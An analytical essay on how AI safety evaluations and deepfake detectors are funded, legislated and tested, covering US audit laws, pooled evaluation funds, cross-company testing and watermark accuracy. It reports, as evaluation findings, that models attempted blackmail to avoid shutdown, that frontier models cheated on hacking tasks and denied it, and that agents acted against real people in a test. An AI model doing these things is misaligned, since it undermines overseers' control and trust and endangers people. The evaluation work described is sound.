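Kalkar and colleagues also criticise developers for paying for checks on themselves. One of their examples is Anthropic's September 2026 partnership with the consultancy Accenture on an evaluation practice. In a policy framework that June, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces in part, Anthropic had recommended evaluators with no financial interest in the developer, and government or pooled funding to keep them independent. Until that funding exists, however, developers will still be paying their evaluators.

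This is the weakest of the four arguments for stopping developers from building detectors. A company that sells a defence has a reason to make it work, because customers may leave if it fails. The conflict of interest matters more when the company measures how serious the threat is, so somebody with nothing to sell should at least repeat that measurement.

### Laws that rely on outside checks

Several US states passed laws in 2026 that reflect these arguments. The laws mostly concern audits of AI companies and their systems, and they still let developers run their own tests.

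Illinois has the strictest requirement for frontier AI. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that build models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026). Auditors must have suitable expertise and no specified conflicts of interest. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

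The developer decides what to redact, but only for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the state has no explicit right to see the unredacted version. The audit is also narrow, since it checks whether the company complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, and each company writes its own framework. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, says that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. So the Illinois audit gives outsiders a partial check on the company's claims but does little about dangers the company has overlooked.

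California has concentrated on deciding who is fit to audit. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to hire one. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the verifier still has an interest in being hired again.

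The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from selling the audits it covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators softened the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier version would have banned this for 12 months after the audit, but the official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

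Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that another new California law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits.

Connecticut's HB 5222, which the governor signed on 2 June 2026 according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026), lets the state approve up to five verifiers for a voluntary pilot. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. California's SB 813 similarly makes an audit relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm. These provisions give companies a reason to seek verification, but also a reason to look for a lenient verifier, because a favourable report could save them money in court.

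The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would go further than any of these. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would need an annual compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would also need a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would have to conduct assessments at least every six months, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

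The licensed verifier would judge whether, with a company's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which answers Wisor's objection to the Illinois audit. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The bill went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its sponsors also intend it to override state laws on frontier AI audits, including Illinois's, so Congress could replace the Illinois requirement before the first audit.

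### Cost, expertise, standards and capture

Outside checks cost money, take staff time and create legal risk. Cooley warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to consider what legal privilege might protect. Supporters of outside checks reply that only the riskiest systems need them. The $5 million in the earlier illustration would be at most 1% of the annual revenue of any company that the Illinois audit covers. Companies could tolerate that fee but would still fear what the auditor might find.

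A shortage of auditors is a more serious obstacle. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups called the existing system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Brundage and colleagues also list expanding the supply of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges. But firms have little reason to train auditors before anyone must hire them, and legislators hesitate to require audits before the auditors exist. California is trying to solve this by setting qualifications for auditors first, and Illinois by setting a date for mandatory audits. The Illinois deadline comes a year before California's register of auditors has to open, so the first mandatory frontier audits may take place without an established system for vetting auditors.

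According to Dougherty, TechNet also complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions without national standards. This objection applies more to the FRONTIER Act, because deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh a catastrophe takes much more judgment than checking whether a company followed its own written plan, as Illinois would require. Illinois's audits could be ready sooner, but the FRONTIER Act's question is more important, and auditors probably won't be ready to answer it by 2028.

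Different state rules could also multiply the work. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws for this reason, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while OpenAI supported them and called for national requirements. SB 813 directs the state agency to follow existing professional standards where practicable and to accept suitable reports that companies prepared for other purposes. A single federal standard would address the problem more completely, but a weak standard, or one shaped by the industry, would then apply everywhere.

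The central objection to this case is that independent auditors can be captured, and a captured auditor gives the public false confidence. Kalkar and colleagues point to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Under the issuer-pays arrangement, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go to another agency if one did not give them the top rating. AI companies that choose their own auditors could do the same.

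Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards: public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body that audits the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would add a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent. These measures are sensible, but a report can only expose capture after it has begun. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, studied audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that requiring audits is unlikely on its own to make AI developers accountable. Much depends on who selects the auditors, what they can see and what happens after they report a problem. California's SB 813 lets the company choose its auditor, and so does the Illinois law, provided the choice meets its rules on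 expertise and conflicts of interest.

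## The case for dividing the work

Companies that choose their own auditors can influence them, but outsiders cannot do the whole job without the developer's help. Supporters of a third position, dividing the work, want the developer to provide inside access and money without the control that usually comes with them, while others build, run or test the detector.

There are several ways to do this. They move different tasks to different people, so each removes some conflicts of interest and leaves others.

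### A shared detector for every company's marks

In the simplest design, each developer watermarks its generator's output, and a shared body builds and runs one detector that reads all the watermarks. That body could be a public agency, a nonprofit or a group of companies. Each developer still has to use its inside access to install the watermark and provide whatever is needed to read it. The EU Code allows a shared detector, and California's SB 1000 lets a company rely on someone else's tool.

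A company can then no longer avoid embarrassment by offering a poor detector or none at all. But it still decides how durable its watermark is, and a more durable one may cost more or slightly spoil the image. Let c be the share of AI-generated images that come from participating companies, m the share of their marks that survive copying and editing, and r the share of surviving marks that the detector recognises:

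share of AI-generated images detected = c × m × r

With invented values of 80%, 70% and 99%, the shared detector finds about 55% of AI-generated images. A perfect detector would raise this only to 56%, but increasing the share of marks that survive from 70% to 90% would raise it to 71%. Most of the possible improvement therefore depends on marking, the one task the developer kept. An independent tester should measure each company's marks separately and publish the results by name. The tester should be independent because the companies that run the shared body have a common interest in avoiding this.

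### How a pooled fund would work

Reading a watermark is routine, but evaluating an AI model takes expert judgment, and somebody has to pay the experts. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund, in which companies pay but do not choose who checks them:

1. A law requires companies to pay a fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected work, including how many model families a company has and how complex they are to assess.
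2. A fund administrator collects the money. A publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees, and an independent auditor checks its accounts every year.
3. A separate oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified, and for what kind of work. An evaluator approved for classroom tutoring software could not automatically assess a model's hacking skills.
4. Qualified evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee rejects inadequate plans before it compares prices.
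5. The administrator assigns the job. The company can object if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but it cannot pick a replacement.
6. The administrator pays the evaluator in stages: after it has collected the data, after it has delivered evidence that others can inspect, and after it has submitted the final assessment.

The evaluator is paid, whatever it finds, if certified staff did the work and followed the approved plan, with any changes explained. A bonus for a favourable report would encourage the evaluator to overlook problems, while a payment for each problem would encourage it to exaggerate. At $50,000 per flaw, an evaluator with 20 doubtful findings could earn another $1 million by reporting them all as real. Kalkar and colleagues rule out both kinds of payment. They would even keep the findings from the administrator, which doesn't need them to decide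 whether the work is complete.

Paying for completed work has its own weakness, because an evaluator that carries out an unambitious plan still earns the full fee. Kalkar and colleagues would have the oversight body review the quality of the work and let its reviews influence who gets future jobs. They would also reserve part of the fund for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

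Under this design, the developer supplies access and money, and the assigned evaluator builds and runs the test. The oversight body checks the evaluator's work, while regulators, courts and insurers decide what to do about the findings. This removes the evaluator's fear of losing a customer, which is the main defect of issuer-pays, but not its fear of losing access. As Brundage and colleagues point out, developers currently take part in outside assessments voluntarily, so an assessor that wants to see the next model may soften its criticism of this one. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that could make binding decisions about access. Without something like it, a company could pay its full fee and still withhold information the evaluator needs.

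The companies could also lobby together for lower fees, which would weaken every evaluator at once. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, who have a direct interest in accurate results because they pay when something goes wrong. They don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence about how well any of the alternatives works.

### The precedents for the fund

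Kalkar and colleagues borrow parts of the fund from existing institutions, none of which does the whole job.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. The law requires those companies to fund the board, and they face legal action if they don't. This is a good precedent for collecting money from an entire industry and for inspecting auditors. But the fees fund only the board. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, which is the practice the pooled fund is supposed to end.

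Drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines since 1992. These fees show that a company can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. The company is responsible for the clinical trials, and the agency reviews the results and can refuse to approve the drug. An evaluator paid from the AI fund would do the testing itself but have no power to stop a release, because Kalkar and colleagues want its findings to be evidence for other people's decisions.

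The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, each independently of the sponsors. This separation is worth copying, but the institute studies questions that concern the whole industry, not whether one carmaker's next model is dangerous, so an individual company has less reason to fight a particular result.

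A less prominent example in the paper better matches the assignment of evaluators. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. But it can also let the firm appoint the reviewer, and the power is meant for specific concerns, not routine checks on every product.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, shows why the payments should be compulsory. Meta put $130 million, intended to last six years, into a trust for the board. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board depends on Meta to add more.

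### Rivals testing each other's models

A developer's competitors can also serve as qualified testers. They already have the staff and the tests, and they have no reason to hide the developer's faults. The competitor builds the test, runs it and publishes the result, while the developer supplies access.

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results that August. Each company also relaxed some safeguards outside its own models that would have interfered with the other's tests.

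OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's best model, o3, at following the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them.
- **Jailbreaks**, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini. Rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past was particularly effective against them.
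- **Invented facts.** The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in these tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.
- **Scheming**, or covertly working against instructions. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall.

Anthropic focused on models' behavior in long conversations and in invented situations that tempt them to do harm. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, one method had an AI investigator examine each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped simulated users with requests such as planning terrorist attacks much more readily than o3 or the Claude models did. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 in most respects. Every model tested would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down when the scenario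 gave it a strong motive and a clear opportunity.

Each company had less access to the other's models than the other's own staff had. OpenAI tested the Claude models through the public interface. Some of Anthropic's tests relied on writing the beginning of a model's answer, which OpenAI's interface did not let outsiders do. Most of Anthropic's tests also used a format that did not suit OpenAI's models and may have put them at a disadvantage. Because every model was already on sale, the exercise could not have delayed a dangerous release.

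Scoring was also a problem. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, which could have favoured Claude. On one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, an automatic grader marked many safe answers as failures, especially when a model redirected a request instead of bluntly refusing it. These mistakes lowered the Claude models' scores the most. OpenAI checked many of the answers by hand and concluded that the errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models, but a less scrupulous competitor could have published the raw scores.

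Rivals that test each other may be too harsh or too lenient, and leniency is harder to notice. VentureBeat reported that the two companies hoped the tests would help businesses choose between models, so a company could lose customers over a bad result. Suppose a harsh report moves $10 million of profit from the tested company to the tester, and also costs each company $3 million because customers lose confidence in AI. If only one company writes a harsh report, it gains $7 million and its rival loses $13 million. If both do, each loses $6 million, and if neither does, neither loses anything. A company that expects to test its rival only once therefore does better by writing a harsh report. Two companies that expect to test each other every year do better by staying lenient, which harms the public.

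The 2025 results fit neither pattern well, since each company reported that the other's models were better than its own in some ways. But this was a single exercise between volunteers, and OpenAI used its report to advertise improvements in GPT-5, which it had just released. A tester that needs a competitor's permission can also lose it over a commercial dispute. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that on 1 August Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's programming interface, saying that OpenAI had violated its terms of service, after finding that OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool while testing GPT-5. OpenAI's spokesperson described such access as useful for benchmarking and improving safety.

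These rivals share some interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight ones. If closed-model companies tested everyone's models, makers of open models would have good reason to distrust the results. Publishing the test materials, as Anthropic planned to do, helps guard against both lenient and hostile testing because others can repeat the tests. Rival testing can therefore provide useful new tests and second opinions, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

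### Public bodies that build the tests

A government institute can build a test, run it on every company's models and publish the results. The developers need only supply access. The institute has no competing product, and taxpayers fund it. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, which makes it much larger than the main nonprofit evaluators.

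A public body is well placed to make comparisons that companies would dispute if a competitor made them. The AI Security Institute measured the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Both sides of the argument over open models need this estimate of the gap, and neither could credibly produce it alone. The institute also tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

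Public funding removes the commercial conflict but leaves political ones. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the UK's AI Security Institute their newest models until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes this as the institute's second setback that month, since Anthropic had already declined to submit another model. The institute usually tests models before their public release, but it cannot require developers to provide them. In its October statement, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. A government with authority over the company can obtain access more easily, but it may also want its own country's AI companies to succeed.

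Governments can be secretive as well. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can't judge whether a test is demanding if they don't know what it is. Taylor (2026), who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, calls for public, standardised testing tools in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. But Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep some of their methods private, because publishing them could spoil later tests. These positions are compatible if the public body publishes its methods and standards but keeps the exact questions secret and replaces them regularly.

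A public tester can also make serious mistakes. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking tests. It paused its riskiest tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. It was able to resume most testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a country relies on one institute for all its dangerous-capability tests, a pause like this leaves it with none, so another qualified body should be able to take over.

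### An example: a voice-cloning product

Suppose a company sells software that can copy anyone's voice from a short recording. Fraudsters use it to telephone banks and impersonate customers. A divided arrangement could assign the five tasks like this:

| Task | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying inside access | The voice-cloning company | Watermarks every clip, records which account made it, and gives the builder and tester early versions of the software |
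| Building the tool | A specialist audio firm, chosen and paid by a pooled fund | Builds a detector that reads the watermark in a telephone call |
| Running it | Banks | Check incoming calls |
| Testing how well it works | A public laboratory | Measures errors on real telephone lines, in many languages and accents, and publishes them |
| Publishing or acting on the result | Banks and a regulator | Banks call the customer back before moving money, and the regulator orders repairs if the error rates are too high |

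Dividing the work lets each party do what it has the information to do, and it prevents the developer from choosing an easy test. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls a day and 100 of them use cloned voices. A detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of the clones and wrongly flags 999 honest callers. Only about one in twelve flagged calls uses a cloned voice, so calling the customer back is sensible but freezing the account is not. The company that built the voice cloner would not know how many honest customers a bank is willing to inconvenience, which is a reason to let the banks decide how to respond.

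The arrangement does not cover clones made with another company's unmarked software. The audio firm would need to build a second detector for those that works from the sound alone.

### Who is answerable when a divided system fails

Dividing the work makes it easier for each party to blame the others. In the voice-cloning example, the watermark must survive the call, the detector must recognise it, and the bank must run the detector and act on the flag. If each of these four steps meets a 95% target and failures are independent, the system still stops only 81% of fraudulent calls.

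Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency was answerable for its automated system but depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for the system's data. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency failed to provide it completely and on time, which delayed later audits.

Good records would help establish which part failed. In the example, the company's logs would show whether it had marked the clip, and a recording of the call would show whether the detector could read the mark. But a defrauded customer should not have to investigate this. The law could require the bank to compensate the customer first and then let it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The bank is the better choice because the customer at least knows which bank it is.

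### Secrets and delays

Every additional party with inside access is another possible source of leaks, but the risk varies greatly with the design. A shared detector needs only the means to read each participating company's watermark, though a thief who obtained the means to read them all could learn to forge or remove every company's marks. Evaluators may need training records or unreleased models, which are riskiest to share with rivals. This is one reason cross-testing is easiest with products already on the market.

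Kalkar and colleagues suggest security checks on evaluators, controlled computer environments that limit copying, and the loss of official status for anyone who mishandles secrets. They would give the full findings to the company and the oversight body, and give the public a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. Brundage and colleagues add that a few members of an audit team could examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices. These precautions are common in other industries, but there is no agreement yet on how much protection AI companies' secrets need. Companies will resist giving access if the protection is too weak, but they can use confidentiality to hide bad results if it is too strong.

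Handing work to another party also takes time. Kalkar and colleagues report that the leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. Suppose the pooled fund takes two weeks to receive bids, one to hear objections, two to settle access and four to run the tests. The result arrives after nine weeks, when the company may already have released its next model.

The administrator could avoid much of this delay by assigning an evaluator to each company for a fixed term and settling access in advance, leaving only the four weeks of testing. A long relationship could make the evaluator too friendly with the company, so the administrator would have to rotate evaluators between terms. Brundage and colleagues also recommend automatic monitoring of frequent changes, with deeper reviews of major releases and serious incidents.

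A longer delay comes before the first evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan, including the oversight body, the fund administrator and the organisations that would certify evaluators, either do not exist or have no mandate for this work.

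## Whether inside access makes a better deepfake detector

Dividing the work is worthwhile only if the developer's inside access makes the detector much better. Deepfakes are a good test case because developers and outsiders have both built detectors for the same kinds of content, and a few people have tested them side by side. Developers mostly read watermarks they added themselves, while outsiders mostly search for traces that a generator leaves by accident.

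### How a watermark works

Google DeepMind's SynthID has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, by Google's count. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the version for images. It has two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that looks for it, and Google trains them together:

1. The encoder changes an image's pixels slightly. A limit on the visible difference keeps the changes too small to notice.
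2. The training program alters the marked image at random, for instance by cropping, rotating or compressing it.
3. The decoder examines altered images, some marked and some not, and guesses which ones carry the mark.
4. The program adjusts the networks to make wrong guesses rarer, then repeats the process with new images.

Let f be the encoder, g the decoder, x an image, τ a random alteration and ℓ the penalty for a wrong guess. Training looks for the f and g that give the lowest average of

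ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), unmarked), with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here d measures how different the marked image looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference that Google will accept. A larger ε allows a stronger mark that survives more damage to the image, but it also makes the image look worse. The mark can also carry a message, such as which company's generator made the image, though a longer message is harder to recover from a damaged image.

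After training, the encoder marks each new image before the user receives it. When somebody later checks a file, the decoder gives it a score, and the detector has to decide whether the score is high enough. Gowal and colleagues do this by comparing it with the scores of reference images that they know to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of reference images that score at least as high) / (number of reference images + 1)

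If 4 of 9,999 reference images score at least as high as the file, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A detector that flags only files with p of 0.1% or less will wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unmarked images, as long as the reference images resemble the ones people upload. It can also return no verdict in doubtful cases.

Audio watermarking follows the same steps, except that the encoder changes the sound's component frequencies instead of pixels. The detector can then report which segments of a recording carry the mark.

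Nobody can read the mark without the matching decoder, because the pattern is invisible and varies from image to image. Google trained the encoder to fit each mark to its image so that a forger could not copy it onto another one. The decoder's learned parameters are in effect the only description of what to look for. Google keeps them private because someone with a copy could try thousands of tiny changes to an image until one hid the mark or forged it. Even without them, an attacker who can submit enough images to the detector, or who has the same images with and without the mark, may be able to train a substitute decoder.

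Google's SynthID needs little inside access. Its encoder works on a finished picture and requires no knowledge of the generator that made it, so other companies, including OpenAI, can use it too. The developer matters because it controls the output before anyone else receives it. Some other watermarks are built into the generation process, which can avoid any loss of quality, but each generator may then need its own detector.

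### How often detectors find the watermark

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 ordinary alterations, including crops, filters, added text and combinations of changes, and set the detector's threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the harshest settings. The closest competitor was WAM, a watermark from Meta.

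| Alterations | True positive rate, SynthID-O | True positive rate, WAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All 30, at random strengths | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30, at their harshest | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combinations of changes, at their harshest | 98.06% | 55.96% |

If 1% of images were fake and every fake carried the mark, a detector with a 99.72% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would be correct for about 91% of the images it flagged.

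Google ran the tests itself, though, and chose the alterations. Gowal and colleagues say that earlier watermarking research often overlooked simple changes such as small rotations and flips, so including them favours a watermark trained to withstand them. Even the harshest settings do not simulate a deliberate attacker, who could have another AI model redraw the picture, which might remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

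Independent tests have been smaller and have had worse results. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) reports the first independent assessment of OpenAI's use of SynthID. Ali, a researcher at the UK's Alan Turing Institute, collected AI-generated images that people had posted on X in the week after OpenAI launched GPT-Image-2 in April 2026. OpenAI's checking page found the SynthID watermark in only 36 of 200 images (18%).

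That figure makes the watermark look worse than it was. None of the 145 images posted before 25 April had a readable mark, so OpenAI had probably not started adding it by then. The page found the mark in 36 of the 55 images posted from that day on, or 65%. Some of the other 19 may have been made before the change, and others may have lost their marks through editing or being uploaded to X. The 65% is a reasonable guide to the results someone checking suspicious pictures that week would have got, but because of those 19 images it is not a fair measure of the decoder.

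The page raised no false alarms on 200 genuine photographs. With a sample that small, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.8%, which is 18 times the rate in Google's tests.

Meta's watermark did badly in a Reuters test of cropping. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, report that Meta's detector recognised all 40 original images from the company's Muse Image generator, but failed to verify 55% of them after journalists cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. Meta's website had said that the detector could identify cropped images. The company replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. People often crop pictures without meaning to deceive anyone, so Meta should have caught this problem before release.

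Apparent false alarms have also reached the public. On 21 October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. They could be mistaken, because a colleague could have edited a picture with an AI tool without telling them. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The company says it handles more than a million checks a day, so even a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms daily if all of those files were unmarked.

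When a mark survives, however, it can quickly settle whether a picture is fake. In September 2026 a picture circulated online that appeared to show the UK home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, wearing a keffiyeh as a headscarf. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) identified it as a fake from its SynthID mark, which also showed that the picture came from OpenAI's tools. An outside detector could have flagged the picture as suspicious, but it could only have estimated which generator made it.

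### The public SynthID portal

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Journalists and researchers had been testing it since 2025. The site checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google says Apple will join soon.

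Simons (2026) explains in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that, before the portal opened, Google's Gemini chatbot could read only marks from Google's own tools, and OpenAI's page could read only OpenAI's. The portal partly provides the single service that Knott and colleagues wanted, but one of the developers runs it, and people must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

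Several large companies remain outside Google's SynthID Detector portal, including Meta, which has its own watermark and checker. The portal also does not cover text, which OpenAI began watermarking in ChatGPT the same week after holding the technology back for years, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*.

*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the terms of use bar people from checking files in bulk with software, and that there are daily limits. These restrictions make it harder for attackers to learn how the decoder works, but also for researchers to measure how often it is wrong. Google's documents for the portal give no accuracy rates. Ali had the same difficulty with OpenAI's page, which had tight limits and no interface for automated checks, so testing 400 images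 took about four days. By the statistical method Ali used, a tester would need about 3,700 genuine images with no false alarms to show that the false positive rate was below 0.1%. At 100 images a day, that would take more than five weeks. Google could solve this by giving a few independent testers a higher limit under supervision.

As with California's verification tools, an empty result does not show that a file is genuine. The mark may be gone, or the generator may not have used SynthID at the time. Suppose that half of the suspicious pictures a newspaper receives are fake, that 60% of the fakes come from participating companies, and that the portal recognises 99% of those. If the portal finds no mark in a picture, the chance that it is fake falls from 50% to about 29%. That result is useful, but it is not enough to justify publishing the picture.

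A watermark doesn't show how much of a picture is artificial, either. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) used Google's AI tools to create a picture of Donald Trump and the politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini said that someone had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men, but the entire picture was fake. The watermark would have shown only that Google's AI had made or edited the image, and Gemini's mistake could have persuaded a reader that the meeting took place.

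### How outsiders look for traces

The usual way to build a trace-based detector is to label thousands of examples as real or fake, train a model to tell them apart, and choose a score above which an example counts as fake. The traces may include unnatural textures, odd patterns in the fine detail of an image, or movements that don't match from one video frame to the next.

Another method uses a generator to detect the sort of image it produces. The detector passes an image through the generator, which tries to reconstruct it, and measures the difference between the original and the copy. A generator can usually copy its own sort of output more closely than it can copy a photograph, so a very small difference suggests a fake.

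Both methods can detect irrelevant differences between real and fake pictures. If most of the real pictures in a training set are compressed JPEG files and most of the fakes are not, a model can score well by recognising compression. *VendorBench-100* (2026) lists this among the known flaws in such datasets, and *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts. A detector that relies on them may do very well in the laboratory and then fail on pictures from social media.

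*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) documented this failure using 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, collected from 88 websites and in 52 languages. It measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of the best open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A 45% fall would take a detector from 0.95 to 0.52. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none reached 90% accuracy.

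Tests from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) compared twenty detectors on images from ten generators released over four years. The best accuracy fell from 99.5% to 76%. *LAION-Mobile* reports worse results for twelve published detectors on 10,000 images from a 2026 competition. The best had an AUC of 0.62, and five did worse than chance, tending to give real images higher scores than fakes. At a false positive rate of 5%, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes.

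Ali's results were much better, and they come from images in real circulation. Ali ran four outside detectors on the same 400 images as OpenAI's page:

| Detector | Fakes found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's watermark page | 36 | 0 |
| Hive, a commercial detector | 168 | 0 |
| SigLIP2 classifier (open source) | 169 | 38 |
| SigLIP2 and DINOv2 combined (open source) | 159 | 22 |
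| Community Forensics (open source) | 19 | 0 |

Hive detected more than four times as many fakes as the watermark did, with no false alarms. Training probably contributed to its success. Hive correctly named GPT-Image-2 as the most likely source of 117 of the fakes, so its maker must have already added that generator. The three open-source detectors were older than GPT-Image-2. Two of them still caught most of its images, but they also flagged many genuine photographs as fake. Community Forensics' main problem was its threshold. Its scores separated real images from fakes, so resetting the threshold would have helped considerably.

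Ali's test may have made false alarms too easy to avoid, because its genuine photographs dated from 2004 to early 2014, before phones processed pictures as heavily as they do now. *LAION-Mobile* found high false positive rates on smartphone photographs, which is a reason to repeat the test with recent ones.

Outside detectors are also easy to fool on purpose. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* tested twenty detectors on images with small changes designed to deceive them, and all twenty fell below 2% accuracy. The paper proposes a more cautious test that certifies a picture as real only if no known generator can reproduce it faithfully. The test is set to wrongly certify at most 1% of generated images, which means some genuine pictures receive no certificate. A court or newspaper may prefer that to a detector that always answers and is often wrong.

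### Whether developers are better at finding traces

A developer could also use its inside access to build a better trace-based detector, without adding a watermark. The best-known early evidence comes from Grover, a text generator built to study machine-written fake news. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) gave several detectors 5,000 articles written by Grover and unlimited real news. The best detector not built from Grover told the two apart with 73% accuracy, while one built from Grover reached 92%. The researchers concluded that the best models for generating such text were also the best at detecting it.

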